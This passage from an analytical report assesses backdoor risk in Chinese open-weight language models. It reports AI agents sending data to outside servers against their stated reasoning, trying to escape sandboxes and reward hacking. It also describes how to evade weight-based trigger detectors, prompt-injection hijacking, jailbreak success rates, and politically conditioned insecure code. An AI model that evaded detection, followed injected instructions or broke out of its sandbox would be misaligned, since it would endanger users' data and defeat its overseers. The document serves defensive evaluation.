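It then reports the token with the highest z in any of the layers examined. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it reported "ledger", which ranked first of 49,152 tokens. A tester could then quickly guess the rest of the trigger.

The method identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, a 2019 OpenAI model of similar size. In a separate check, a version of the method that adjusts for differences in training flagged none of six clean models.

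An attacker who has read the paper can defeat the method. One attack planted the backdoor without training the first 13 layers, then made random changes of a normal size to them. The method found none of those triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time. Another attack added the method's formula to the training as a penalty, which also hid the trigger without weakening the backdoor. The paper's models are also tiny, about one seventy-fifth the size of Qwen3.8-27B. According to the same paper, TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, concluded that weight analysis works much less well on large, complex networks.

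| Method | What the tester needs | Size of models tested | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | The model's answers and a known harm to look for | 1–70 billion weights | Trigger first in 14 of 28 cases, when on the list | Common in models that are easy to jailbreak |
| Scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model's files | 0.27–14 billion | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
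| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean reference model | 7–9 billion | Triggered prompts stood out in 8 of 8 | No rate reported |
| Activation differences (Kumar) | The original model and labelled triggers | 0.36 billion | 25% of triggered prompts | None |
| Reading changed weights (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*) | The original model and several clean fine-tunes | About 0.36 billion | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models |

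### When the original developer is the suspect

The last three methods in the table need a clean model, and nobody outside Alibaba has a version of Qwen3.8-27B that they know to be clean. Earlier Qwen releases and raw versions from before the chat training also come from Alibaba. Comparing Qwen3.8-27B with one of these would show what changed in between but would miss a backdoor present in both. Comparing it with a Google or Meta model avoids that problem, but models trained separately differ almost everywhere.

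Activation matching may partly get around this, because the reference model does not have to be the suspect's direct ancestor. But in the hardest cases Haselhorst and colleagues tried, the reference still came from the same family as the suspect. Whether an American model could serve as a reference for a Chinese one is still an open question, and testing this is probably the most useful experiment anyone could run for a group in this position.

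Comparison is much more useful for derivative models. If a student in another country has fine-tuned Qwen and published the result, comparing it with Alibaba's original will show the student's changes whether or not the original is clean. The group can also apply these methods to its own fine-tuned model if some of the training data came from strangers.

Public contests give some idea of how well outsiders can find a trigger they don't already know. In the Jane Street challenge, nobody fully solved more than one of the three altered models, even with the published DeepSeek V3 to compare against. An earlier contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, used smaller models called Pythia. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that searches that used the weights to work backwards to the triggers recovered only about 16% of them, no better than picking sentences at random.

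### What mathematics rules out

Some backdoors may be impossible to find by any practical method. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for certain cases in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

One of their constructions uses a *digital signature*, a code that proves a message came from the holder of a secret key. The planter adds a check that makes the model behave differently only when the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, nobody can produce a valid signature in any realistic amount of time, so testers who query the model will not find an input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes only that digital signatures are secure, which much of online commerce already relies on. The proof covers only testers who are limited to querying the model, and someone reading the weights might notice the added check.

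Another construction hides the backdoor even from people who have all the weights, but only in simple two-layer networks. The first layer of such a network consists of random numbers, and training adjusts only what comes after it. An attacker draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution, and telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Later researchers extended results of this type to image classifiers and to a class of deeper networks in which even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor.

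The proofs about visible weights do not cover large language models, whose layers all change during training. The signature construction should carry over in principle, since a developer could build such a check into a language model. All these results assume an attacker who writes the weights directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites an argument that poisoned training data could not achieve the same thing, because a tester with the weights should be able to reconstruct any trigger check that a model can learn from examples. If the argument is right, the strongest impossibility results apply to a dishonest developer but not to someone who plants documents on the web.

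*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector can work against every possible attacker unless the number of possible inputs is very small, which it never is for a language model. A detector therefore has to rely on assumptions about the attack. The Microsoft scanner, for instance, relies on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. The theorem allows for detectors that work well when their assumptions hold, and the results in the table are consistent with that. But a clean result from any one test covers only the kinds of backdoor that the test was designed to find.

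### How much a pass or a flag should change your mind

Suppose, for illustration, that one model in a hundred has a backdoor, and that a scanner flags 80% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor. The scanner flags 80 of them and misses 20. Of the 9,900 clean models, it flags 495 and passes 9,405.

Of the 9,425 models that pass, 20 have a backdoor, so passing lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.2%. Of the 575 models that the scanner flags, 80 have a backdoor, or about 14%, so a flagged model is probably still clean.

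The 1% is an assumed figure, and nobody has the data to replace it. If the true figure were one in a thousand, a flag would raise the probability of a backdoor to only about 1.6%. A laboratory therefore shouldn't announce that it has found a backdoor based on a score alone. The Microsoft scanner also returns candidate triggers, so the tester can put the suspicious string into a few hundred prompts. If the model reliably misbehaves with the string and never without it, that is far better evidence than the flag.

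The 80% is even more doubtful when the suspect is a capable developer. Anyone can download the published detection tools, so a developer hiding a backdoor could run them before release and adjust the model until it passed. If the scanner then caught none of that developer's backdoors, a pass would leave the probability of a backdoor unchanged at about 1%.

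## What tests of real Chinese models have found

Government agencies, security companies and researchers have tested Chinese models in the form their developers released them, and most of these tests found problems. Several found weak defences, meaning that a stranger can easily talk the model into harmful behaviour, and several found political bias, such as treating Tibet or Taiwan the way the Chinese government would like. No published test appears to have established sabotage, meaning that a developer deliberately trained a model to harm certain users.

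### Agents that obey a stranger

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published its first large evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) against four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally, so the results apply to a copy that a university might download.

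The best-known result concerns *agent hijacking*, also called prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in an email, website or code repository, and an agent that reads it follows them instead of doing its user's task. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details.

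A ratio like this doesn't show how often the attacks worked. Ticong gives figures for one task, in which the attacker wanted the agent to send out two-factor codes, the one-time numbers that confirm a login. R1 tried to send them in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Even 4% is a problem if the attacker can keep trying, and CAISI recommends measuring repeated attempts for a more realistic result. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 99% of the time against R1 and about 34% against the American models.

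Anyone who can put text in front of the agent can exploit this weakness, so it gives DeepSeek no special power over its users. The malicious instruction is also in the document, where an investigator can find it. Hijacking poses little risk to a group that studies a model's internals with no tools attached, but it is a serious reason not to give an R1 agent access to a mailbox.

It may also be temporary. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model Zhipu released in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud servers and placed the model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents. For each malicious task and each place where the instructions could be hidden, it chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None hijacked GLM-5.2.

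A developer can train its model against published attacks, so CAISI also used an automated system that searches for new ones suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. This part of the test used one malicious task and one hiding place, so it covers little of what a determined attacker might try.

In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI left the American developers' extra safeguards on, including filters that run outside the model, while the Chinese models ran without any. The results fairly reflect what an OpenAI customer and a laboratory running a Chinese model on its own server would each get. They do not isolate the difference between the models, because a laboratory running an American open model would also have to supply its own filters.

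### Jailbreaks

In jailbreaking, unlike hijacking, the user is the one trying to get past the safety training. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique in its September 2025 evaluation, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

Private testers had raised the same issue as soon as R1 came out. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) reports that Palo Alto Networks could easily get DeepSeek to give tips on phishing and stealing data. The security firm Enkrypt AI found R1 four times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to write "malware and other insecure code". That figure combines two failings, writing malware on request and writing ordinary code with security flaws. HiddenLayer got past R1's safeguards with jailbreaks, prompt injections and misuse of the model's special control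 tokens, and judged it less secure than other modern models.

In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research organisation FAR.AI (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three jailbreaks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area. The easiest took about 15 minutes and reused, unchanged, a prompt posted on social media to attack the earlier V3.2. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

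Struppek and colleagues tested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API rather than running the weights. A developer can add filters to a hosted service that a downloaded copy would lack, so a downloaded copy is unlikely to be harder to break. Struppek and colleagues report no results for an American model, so their work shows that V4-Pro's safeguards are weak but not that they are weaker than those of gpt-oss or Meta's Llama.

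GLM-5.2 again did better than the DeepSeek models. It refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of CAISI's ten multi-step tasks that involved building working exploits and had no openly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

Weak resistance to jailbreaking matters less if a university group's own staff are the only users, because they could remove the safeguards anyway. CAISI points out that anyone who holds open weights can strip out the refusals, which is true of American weights too. The weakness matters much more if the group lets students or the public chat with the model.

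There is little evidence on American open models. CAISI included gpt-oss in its 2025 evaluation, but its summary averaged the American models together, so the 8% may hide differences between open and closed ones. Its 2026 security tests compared GLM-5.2 only with closed American models. Someone choosing between Qwen3.8-27B and an American open model of similar size has no official comparison of their resistance to attack.

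### Official reports that mostly measure ability

Several other government tests have little bearing on whether a model is safe to run. In November 2025, for example, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and on its agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. CAISI compared it with models including GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and three from DeepSeek, but did not report on hijacking or jailbreaking.

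Kimi K2 Thinking endorsed about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. Such bias could distort a study of political opinion, and a test in one language can miss it. Kimi solved 56% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 43% for gpt-oss. On Cybench, a hacking test, gpt-oss scored 50% and Kimi 40%. The two models are therefore roughly comparable in ability, but these scores don't show whether either is safer.

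CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented graphics cards in April 2026 to measure its ability and cost, and judged it about eight months behind the leading American models. The published evaluation has no security tests, a gap that Struppek and colleagues' work fills.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the UK's AI Security Institute and the American centre, CAISI. The agencies published it on 23 July 2026, after Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 but before it released the weights, which it planned to do by 27 July. They say the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later published the weights.

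The agencies tested how well K3 could attack other computers. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is running code of the model's choice on the target. K3 did not achieve this in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

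K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had deliberate weaknesses, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The agencies also gave K3 access to start with. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems if someone directed it to. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

These results concern how someone could use K3 to harm others. The agencies did not report any test of hijacking or hidden behaviour. As an example of such misuse, House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that an attacker who breached South Korean banks in September and October 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The banks were at risk whether or not they used DeepSeek themselves.

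### How CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1's code

CrowdStrike's November 2025 study comes closest to a search for hidden behaviour. CrowdStrike tested the raw weights of the full R1 model so that no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could affect the answers.

The company wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security areas, such as database access and cryptography. It then changed the standing instructions, which normally told the model only that it was a helpful coding assistant. Some versions named a customer, such as a government organisation, a health-care provider or a well-known American company. Others placed the customer in the USA, Taiwan or Tibet, or said that it was run by Uyghurs, the Falun Gong spiritual movement (banned in China) or the Islamic State. Some did both.

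None of these details affected what the code had to do, so an unbiased model should have produced equally secure code each time. There were 121 versions of the instructions. CrowdStrike sent each task with each version five times:

121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 prompts per model

A second language model graded every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike employee marked 85 answers by hand to check the grader, which identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of them.

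R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of answers when the prompt mentioned no customer, and in 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet. This increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, is the example behind the claim of "up to 50%". Nearly three quarters of the answers to the Tibet prompts still had no severe flaw. CrowdStrike emphasises that the effect is an average and that the trigger words do not produce bad code every time.

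R1's 19% rate of vulnerable code looks ordinary next to the rates of Western open models. CrowdStrike compared R1 with an older 70-billion-weight model that does not reason before answering and a newer 120-billion-weight model that does, from two Western companies it does not name. The newer model wrote vulnerable code less often than R1. The older one wrote it more often than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. When the prompt contains nothing political, a model's age and whether it reasons seem to matter at least as much as its country of origin.

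On its own, the Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate of 19%. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large in about 3% of comparisons. With 120 versions compared against the baseline, three or four such gaps would be unsurprising even in an unbiased model.

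The pattern across subjects is harder to explain by chance. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant increases for several modifiers, and the ones it names (Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet) are all sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The refusals fit this pattern, since R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it.

In some of these refusals, R1's written reasoning described the group as sensitive, settled on concentrating on the technical question and set out a detailed plan. The model then gave a one-line refusal instead of the answer. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because the behaviour must be in the weights. The phrase could mislead readers into thinking that someone in China can switch the model off.

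CrowdStrike's two detailed examples are more alarming than its averages. When asked to write payment code in the programming language PHP for a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly into the program, handled users' data unsafely and produced invalid code. It also told the user that the code followed PayPal's best practices. In a second experiment, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community. R1 produced a working application with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the application didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page.

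CrowdStrike repeated the Uyghur request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the attempts, the code stored passwords with weak protection or none. A request for a football fan club's website also produced flaws, but much milder ones. CrowdStrike deliberately put many known triggers in the Uyghur prompt, so the results show R1 at its worst and give little idea of how often an ordinary user would see such flaws.

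### Whether the insecure code was sabotage

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine what caused the flaws, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training to meet this requirement taught R1 to associate certain groups with something bad, so the model does worse work in general when asked to help them.

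This would be a case of *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training changes a model's behavior in unrelated areas. In the original experiments, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it started giving hostile answers to ordinary questions. CrowdStrike proposes that training a model's political attitudes can likewise affect the code it writes. The idea is plausible, but the company did not test it. It could have done so, for example, by giving a clean model similar political training and measuring its code afterwards.

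Some of the results fit an accident better than a plan. China controls Tibet, so a saboteur who weakened an industrial control system there would damage China's own infrastructure. Invalid code is useless to a spy, who needs the victim to install the program. The planted backdoors described earlier worked more than 90% of the time in several experiments, whereas the Tibet prompt raised the share of vulnerable programs by eight percentage points.

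The averages don't rule out deliberate sabotage. A careful saboteur might prefer a small, deniable effect, and Uyghur and Tibetan activists would be natural targets for Chinese intelligence. But a known training practice and a known side effect could together explain what CrowdStrike saw without any sabotage.

CrowdStrike also tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's answers. It showed nearly all the same biases, often in a more extreme form. An American base model can thus acquire these biases from Chinese training data, and a group that chooses a derivative by the name of its base model may overlook this.

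Some other accounts went further than the evidence. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a public record of harm caused by AI. Its entry *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), made after early press reports of the experiment, classifies it as an incident because of indirect harm, on the grounds that flawed code could cause injury or disruption if someone used it. But CrowdStrike wrote the prompts itself and reported no victim.

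*DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's study alongside Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. An American owner can also shape a model's opinions. Researchers could use CrowdStrike's design to test separately whether Grok writes worse code for people its owner dislikes.

Nobody appears to have published an independent repeat of the R1 experiment. CrowdStrike listed all its modifiers but gave only examples of its coding tasks, so anyone repeating it would have to write their own tasks. A repeat would also be useful because the grader, if it could see the customer's name in the code, might have marked some programs more harshly for reasons unrelated to security.

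### Two reports about Qwen

In October 2026, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) similarly reported that Alibaba's coding model, Qwen3-Coder, systematically wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. Code for an application intended for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. This is a relative increase, unrelated to R1's baseline rate of 19%. If 20 programs in 100 would have been vulnerable anyway, the increase would bring the number to about 24.

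This finding is more worrying than the one about Tibet, because a Chinese intelligence service would want American defence contractors to run weak software. The weaker code could be a side effect of training here too, since Chinese text about American arms companies is often hostile. Researchers could test this by asking an American model to write code for a Chinese military contractor. If the quality also falls there, hostility absorbed from ordinary text becomes the more likely cause in both cases.

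Later the same month, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported behavior that looked much more like a backdoor. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*, Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. During the task, the model tried to send a short piece of placeholder text to a server in Beijing, although it had written in its reasoning that it would not use external tools. The *sandbox*, a closed environment for running untrusted programs, blocked the attempt.

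Cohere then gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it fill in the rest. Some of the addresses the model supplied belonged to Alibaba's servers in China. Critics replied that this test steers the model towards the behaviour, so it cannot show how often the model does this unprompted. They suggested that the model had learned to use those addresses by default because Alibaba trained it on thousands of practice tasks in which agents routinely saved files to Alibaba's own cloud.

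Cohere responded by publishing the raw records of its tests and a script for reproducing the result. One researcher who analysed the records found that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses but saw no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor to extract data. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate, and its co-founder Ivan Zhang said Cohere's own models had also tried to escape their sandboxes. Cohere competes with Alibaba, which is a reason for caution about its emphasis, but the published records let others check its claim.

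The innocent explanation fits what developers have disclosed about their agents. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviews technical papers from Chinese laboratories. The papers describe agents that used network access their sandboxes happened to allow, and some that crashed internal systems. Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in June 2026 that *reward hacking*, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task, is inevitable after enough training. An agent that learned odd habits this way might well contact a server without being asked to.

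A model that uploads files to Beijing would leak the group's real documents if it ran as an agent with an open network connection, whether it did so out of habit or because it had been sabotaged. Qwen3.8-27B belongs to the same generation as the model Cohere tested, so the group should assume that it could have the same habit until the group has checked. The sandbox in Cohere's test stopped the upload regardless of the cause.

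### What cloud hosts say about their own tests

Large Western cloud companies publish very little about their own testing of Chinese models. When Microsoft added DeepSeek R1 to its Azure service in January 2025, it announced that the model had undergone red teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), automated checks of its behaviour and security reviews, but gave no results. In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate committee that the company had modified the model to remove harmful side effects. He did not explain what it had changed.

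Neither statement shows whether Microsoft looked for hidden triggers or how well its methods would have found one. A host has more reason to test for offensive output, which customers notice, than for a trigger phrase they may never type. The researchers described earlier, who took over abandoned model names on Google's and Microsoft's services, even got files containing a reverse shell past both hosts.

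Test results for one copy of a model may also not apply to another. Hosts can add filters or compress the weights, and CAISI cautions that tests of commercial APIs could give different results from its own, especially for security. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with its weights stored at eight bits instead of sixteen because Zhipu appeared to serve that version to its customers. A laboratory that runs the sixteen-bit weights is using a slightly different model, though the two probably behave similarly.

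### Whether anyone has found a planted backdoor

As of November 2026, no public report appears to demonstrate that a Chinese developer planted a backdoor in a model it released. The R1 and Qwen results above come closest, but none of the testers claims to have shown intent.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated American companies' use of Chinese models for seven months. They received classified briefings and reviewed companies' internal evaluation records. They do not allege a planted backdoor in any of their five headline findings. The closest finding is that the models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The report has a classified annex, so the public findings may not include everything the committees know.

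The main tests looked for very little that would expose a rare trigger:

| Tester and date | Model | Who ran the model | What it measured | Compared with | Search for triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | CAISI | Ability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political bias | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | None reported |
| CrowdStrike, November 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller derivative | CrowdStrike | Security of code | Two Western open models, among others | 121 contexts chosen in advance |
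| CAISI, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Not stated | Ability, political bias | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek models | None reported |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Ability, cost | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | None reported |
| Struppek and colleagues, May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, through its API | Jailbreaks | None | None reported |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Ability, hijacking, jailbreaks | Closed American models, other Chinese open models | None reported |
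| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Not stated; weights not yet public | Hacking ability, refusals | Closed American models, GLM-5.2 | None reported |

GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, but a public list would not include an attack that relied on a planted trigger. CrowdStrike's experiment would have caught a trigger that was among its 121 contexts and had a large effect on code. Those contexts included American companies and government organisations, so the experiment is modest evidence against the crudest form of sabotage in R1. It could not have found a trigger that depended on a particular date, file or phrase outside its list.

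Wide use is better evidence against some backdoors than these tests are. People have run Qwen and DeepSeek models on a huge number of tasks, and if one of them reliably did something harmful whenever a common subject came up, somebody would probably have noticed. Wide use gives little assurance against a backdoor that is triggered by a rare phrase or whose effect looks like a normal mistake, and even less assurance about a newly released model.

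Many of the people looking for threats in Chinese models have a strong reason to publish a clear case if they find one. American officials have argued for restrictions on these models, security companies sell protection against such threats, and rival developers compete for the same customers. Chinese developers don't have the same reason to publish, and Colville notes that many of them withhold details of their own safety tests.

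The more likely it is that a backdoor would have been found, the more the lack of any report should lower suspicion. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. If existing tests and use had only a 5% chance of exposing it, the lack of any report lowers the 1% to about 0.95%. If they had a 90% chance, which might be reasonable for a blunt backdoor on a popular subject, it falls to about 0.1%. Both detection rates are guesses. The calculation covers a single model, and someone worried about all Chinese releases together would start from a higher figure.

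If someone found a backdoor, open weights would make the claim unusually easy to check. Once the finder published the trigger, anyone with a verified copy of the model could test it the same day. If the backdoor were real, the trigger would produce the harmful behaviour far more often than similar inputs do, in every copy of that release.

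## Government restrictions on Chinese models

No US law in force appears to stop a private company, university or individual from downloading and running Chinese weights. The binding federal rules on using Chinese models apply to government computers and work for government customers, and those published so far name only DeepSeek. The group with Qwen3.8-27B still has to check each rule, because the rules differ in whom they bind, which models they cover, whether they apply to weights on a private server and what they allow for research.

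| Federal rule in force | Whom it binds | Which models | Weights run locally | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2026, section 1532 | Defense Department, and contractors on its contracts | DeepSeek and High Flyer; others only after further guidance | Covered | Waiver from the Secretary, case by case |
| Defence act for 2026, section 6604 | Intelligence agencies, and anyone running their national security systems | The DeepSeek application and its successors | Unclear | The guidelines must include an exception |
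| Homeland Security order 2026-01 | Civilian agencies and their contractors | DeepSeek, its affiliates, and products built with DeepSeek | Covered, on the order's wording | No general exception; agencies can apply for one |
| Entity List | Anyone exporting controlled items to a listed company | None directly, though Zhipu is listed | Not covered | No exception needed to download |

### Section 1532 and whether it covers Qwen

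The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual US defence policy law, became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). The term covers any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek. It also covers AI from any organisation that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds a stake of at least 20%.

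Summaries differ on whether the section covers other Chinese developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban on DeepSeek, High Flyer and systems from "covered nations", which include China. If that were right, Qwen would be banned throughout the department.

The statute is narrower, and the confusion probably comes from two similar terms. "Covered artificial intelligence" means the DeepSeek and High Flyer models. A "covered artificial intelligence company" is any AI developer that appears on certain US government lists, is domiciled in a covered nation, or is under such a nation's unmitigated ownership, control or influence. Alibaba's AI business in Hangzhou, Moonshot and Zhipu almost certainly each meet at least one of these criteria.

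But the section only requires the Secretary to consider issuing guidance against models from covered companies that he determines are a risk to national security. Contractors have to stop using such a model only if he issues the guidance. For Qwen, he would first have to determine that Alibaba poses such a risk.

There is no clear public sign that he has. A later order from the same department, described below, names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. In November 2026 two House committee chairmen were still urging the government to extend its restrictions beyond DeepSeek. The department could have issued guidance without publicising it, though, so a contractor who wants to use Qwen on a defence project should ask the contracting officer.

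The restriction on DeepSeek covers "any artificial intelligence" that the company developed, even weights on a computer with no network connection. It also covers the smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, which many researchers use because they fit on one graphics card. A defence contractor may therefore be free to use a Qwen model but not DeepSeek's version of it.

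The section doesn't mention derivative models made by other companies. A lawyer could argue either way about whether DeepSeek "developed" Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese product built on DeepSeek V3. A contractor who wants to avoid the argument would treat the Rakuten model as covered.

### Contractors and the research waiver

Under section 1532, a contractor may not use covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract with the Department", so the ban applies to the contract work and not to the whole institution. If a university has a defence contract to study drone navigation, its engineers may not use DeepSeek to write code for that project, but a linguist there with no defence contract may still use it. If both use the same server, the university should keep records of which projects use the model.

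The section refers to contracts, whereas much university research runs on grants, which have conditions of their own.

The Secretary can waive the ban case by case if he determines that a waiver is necessary for one of four purposes:

- scientifically valid research
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security
- counter-terrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities
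- mission-critical functions

The definition of "scientifically valid research" comes from a 2002 law on education research. It covers basic and applied research whose design and interpretation meet accepted scientific standards, so a well-designed AI safety study should qualify.

Necessity is the harder condition to meet. A group that wants DeepSeek only because it is a capable coding assistant would struggle to show that no other model would do, but a group looking for a backdoor in R1 would have a much better case because it cannot do that work on any other model. Researchers can't grant themselves the waiver, and the Secretary has to take whatever steps he considers necessary to reduce the risks. The section sets no deadline for a decision, which could matter more to a short project than the legal test does.

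### Section 6604 and the intelligence agencies

The other provision, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, required the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to write guidelines within 60 days for removing DeepSeek from the agencies' national security systems. The guidelines also apply to systems that contractors run for the agencies.

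Section 6604 covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". This most naturally means the chat app and the hosted service. Someone who loads DeepSeek's weights into general-purpose software is arguably using neither. Section 1532 of the same act uses much broader language, which makes the narrow reading more plausible, but the Director could still have written guidelines that include weights.

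This section restricts research less than section 1532 does. The guidelines must include exceptions for research and national security purposes, along with rules for limiting the risk. Few university groups run intelligence systems, so the section matters mainly to government laboratories and specialised contractors.

### The 2026 orders against DeepSeek

The broadest federal rule on DeepSeek is Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 allows the government to exclude risky technology from its purchases and remove it from its systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security signed the order after an inter-agency council recommended taking these steps against DeepSeek. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) dates the order to 24 July 2026. The public notice appeared in the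 Federal Register on 20 October.

The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they have, along with third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". This goes further than section 1532, since it would probably cover an American firm's chatbot that runs on DeepSeek's weights. It is less clear whether the order covers a model trained on text generated by DeepSeek, because such a model contains none of DeepSeek's weights but was produced partly with DeepSeek's help.

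Most of the stated reasons concern DeepSeek's hosted service. DHS pointed out that the company's servers are in China, account creation collects personal information, and officials' prompts could reach the Chinese government. None of this happens when an agency runs the weights on its own machines. DHS also said the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the concerns could apply to other Chinese models and to American ones.

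The order therefore covers more than the published evidence supports. That may be deliberate, since one rule for everything from DeepSeek is easier to enforce than one that depends on how each office has set up its software. But a laboratory should not take the order as an official finding that DeepSeek's weights contain a backdoor.

The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek under the order. According to the regulations on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, such orders require organisations outside the federal government to remove a product only when acting as prime contractors or subcontractors.

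According to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an alert by lawyers at the firm Wiley, contractors bound by the standard contract clauses must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them on the contract. They must report any they find within three business days. A university that learned that a student had used DeepSeek R1 to label data for a civilian agency's contract would have to report it, even if the student had run the model offline.

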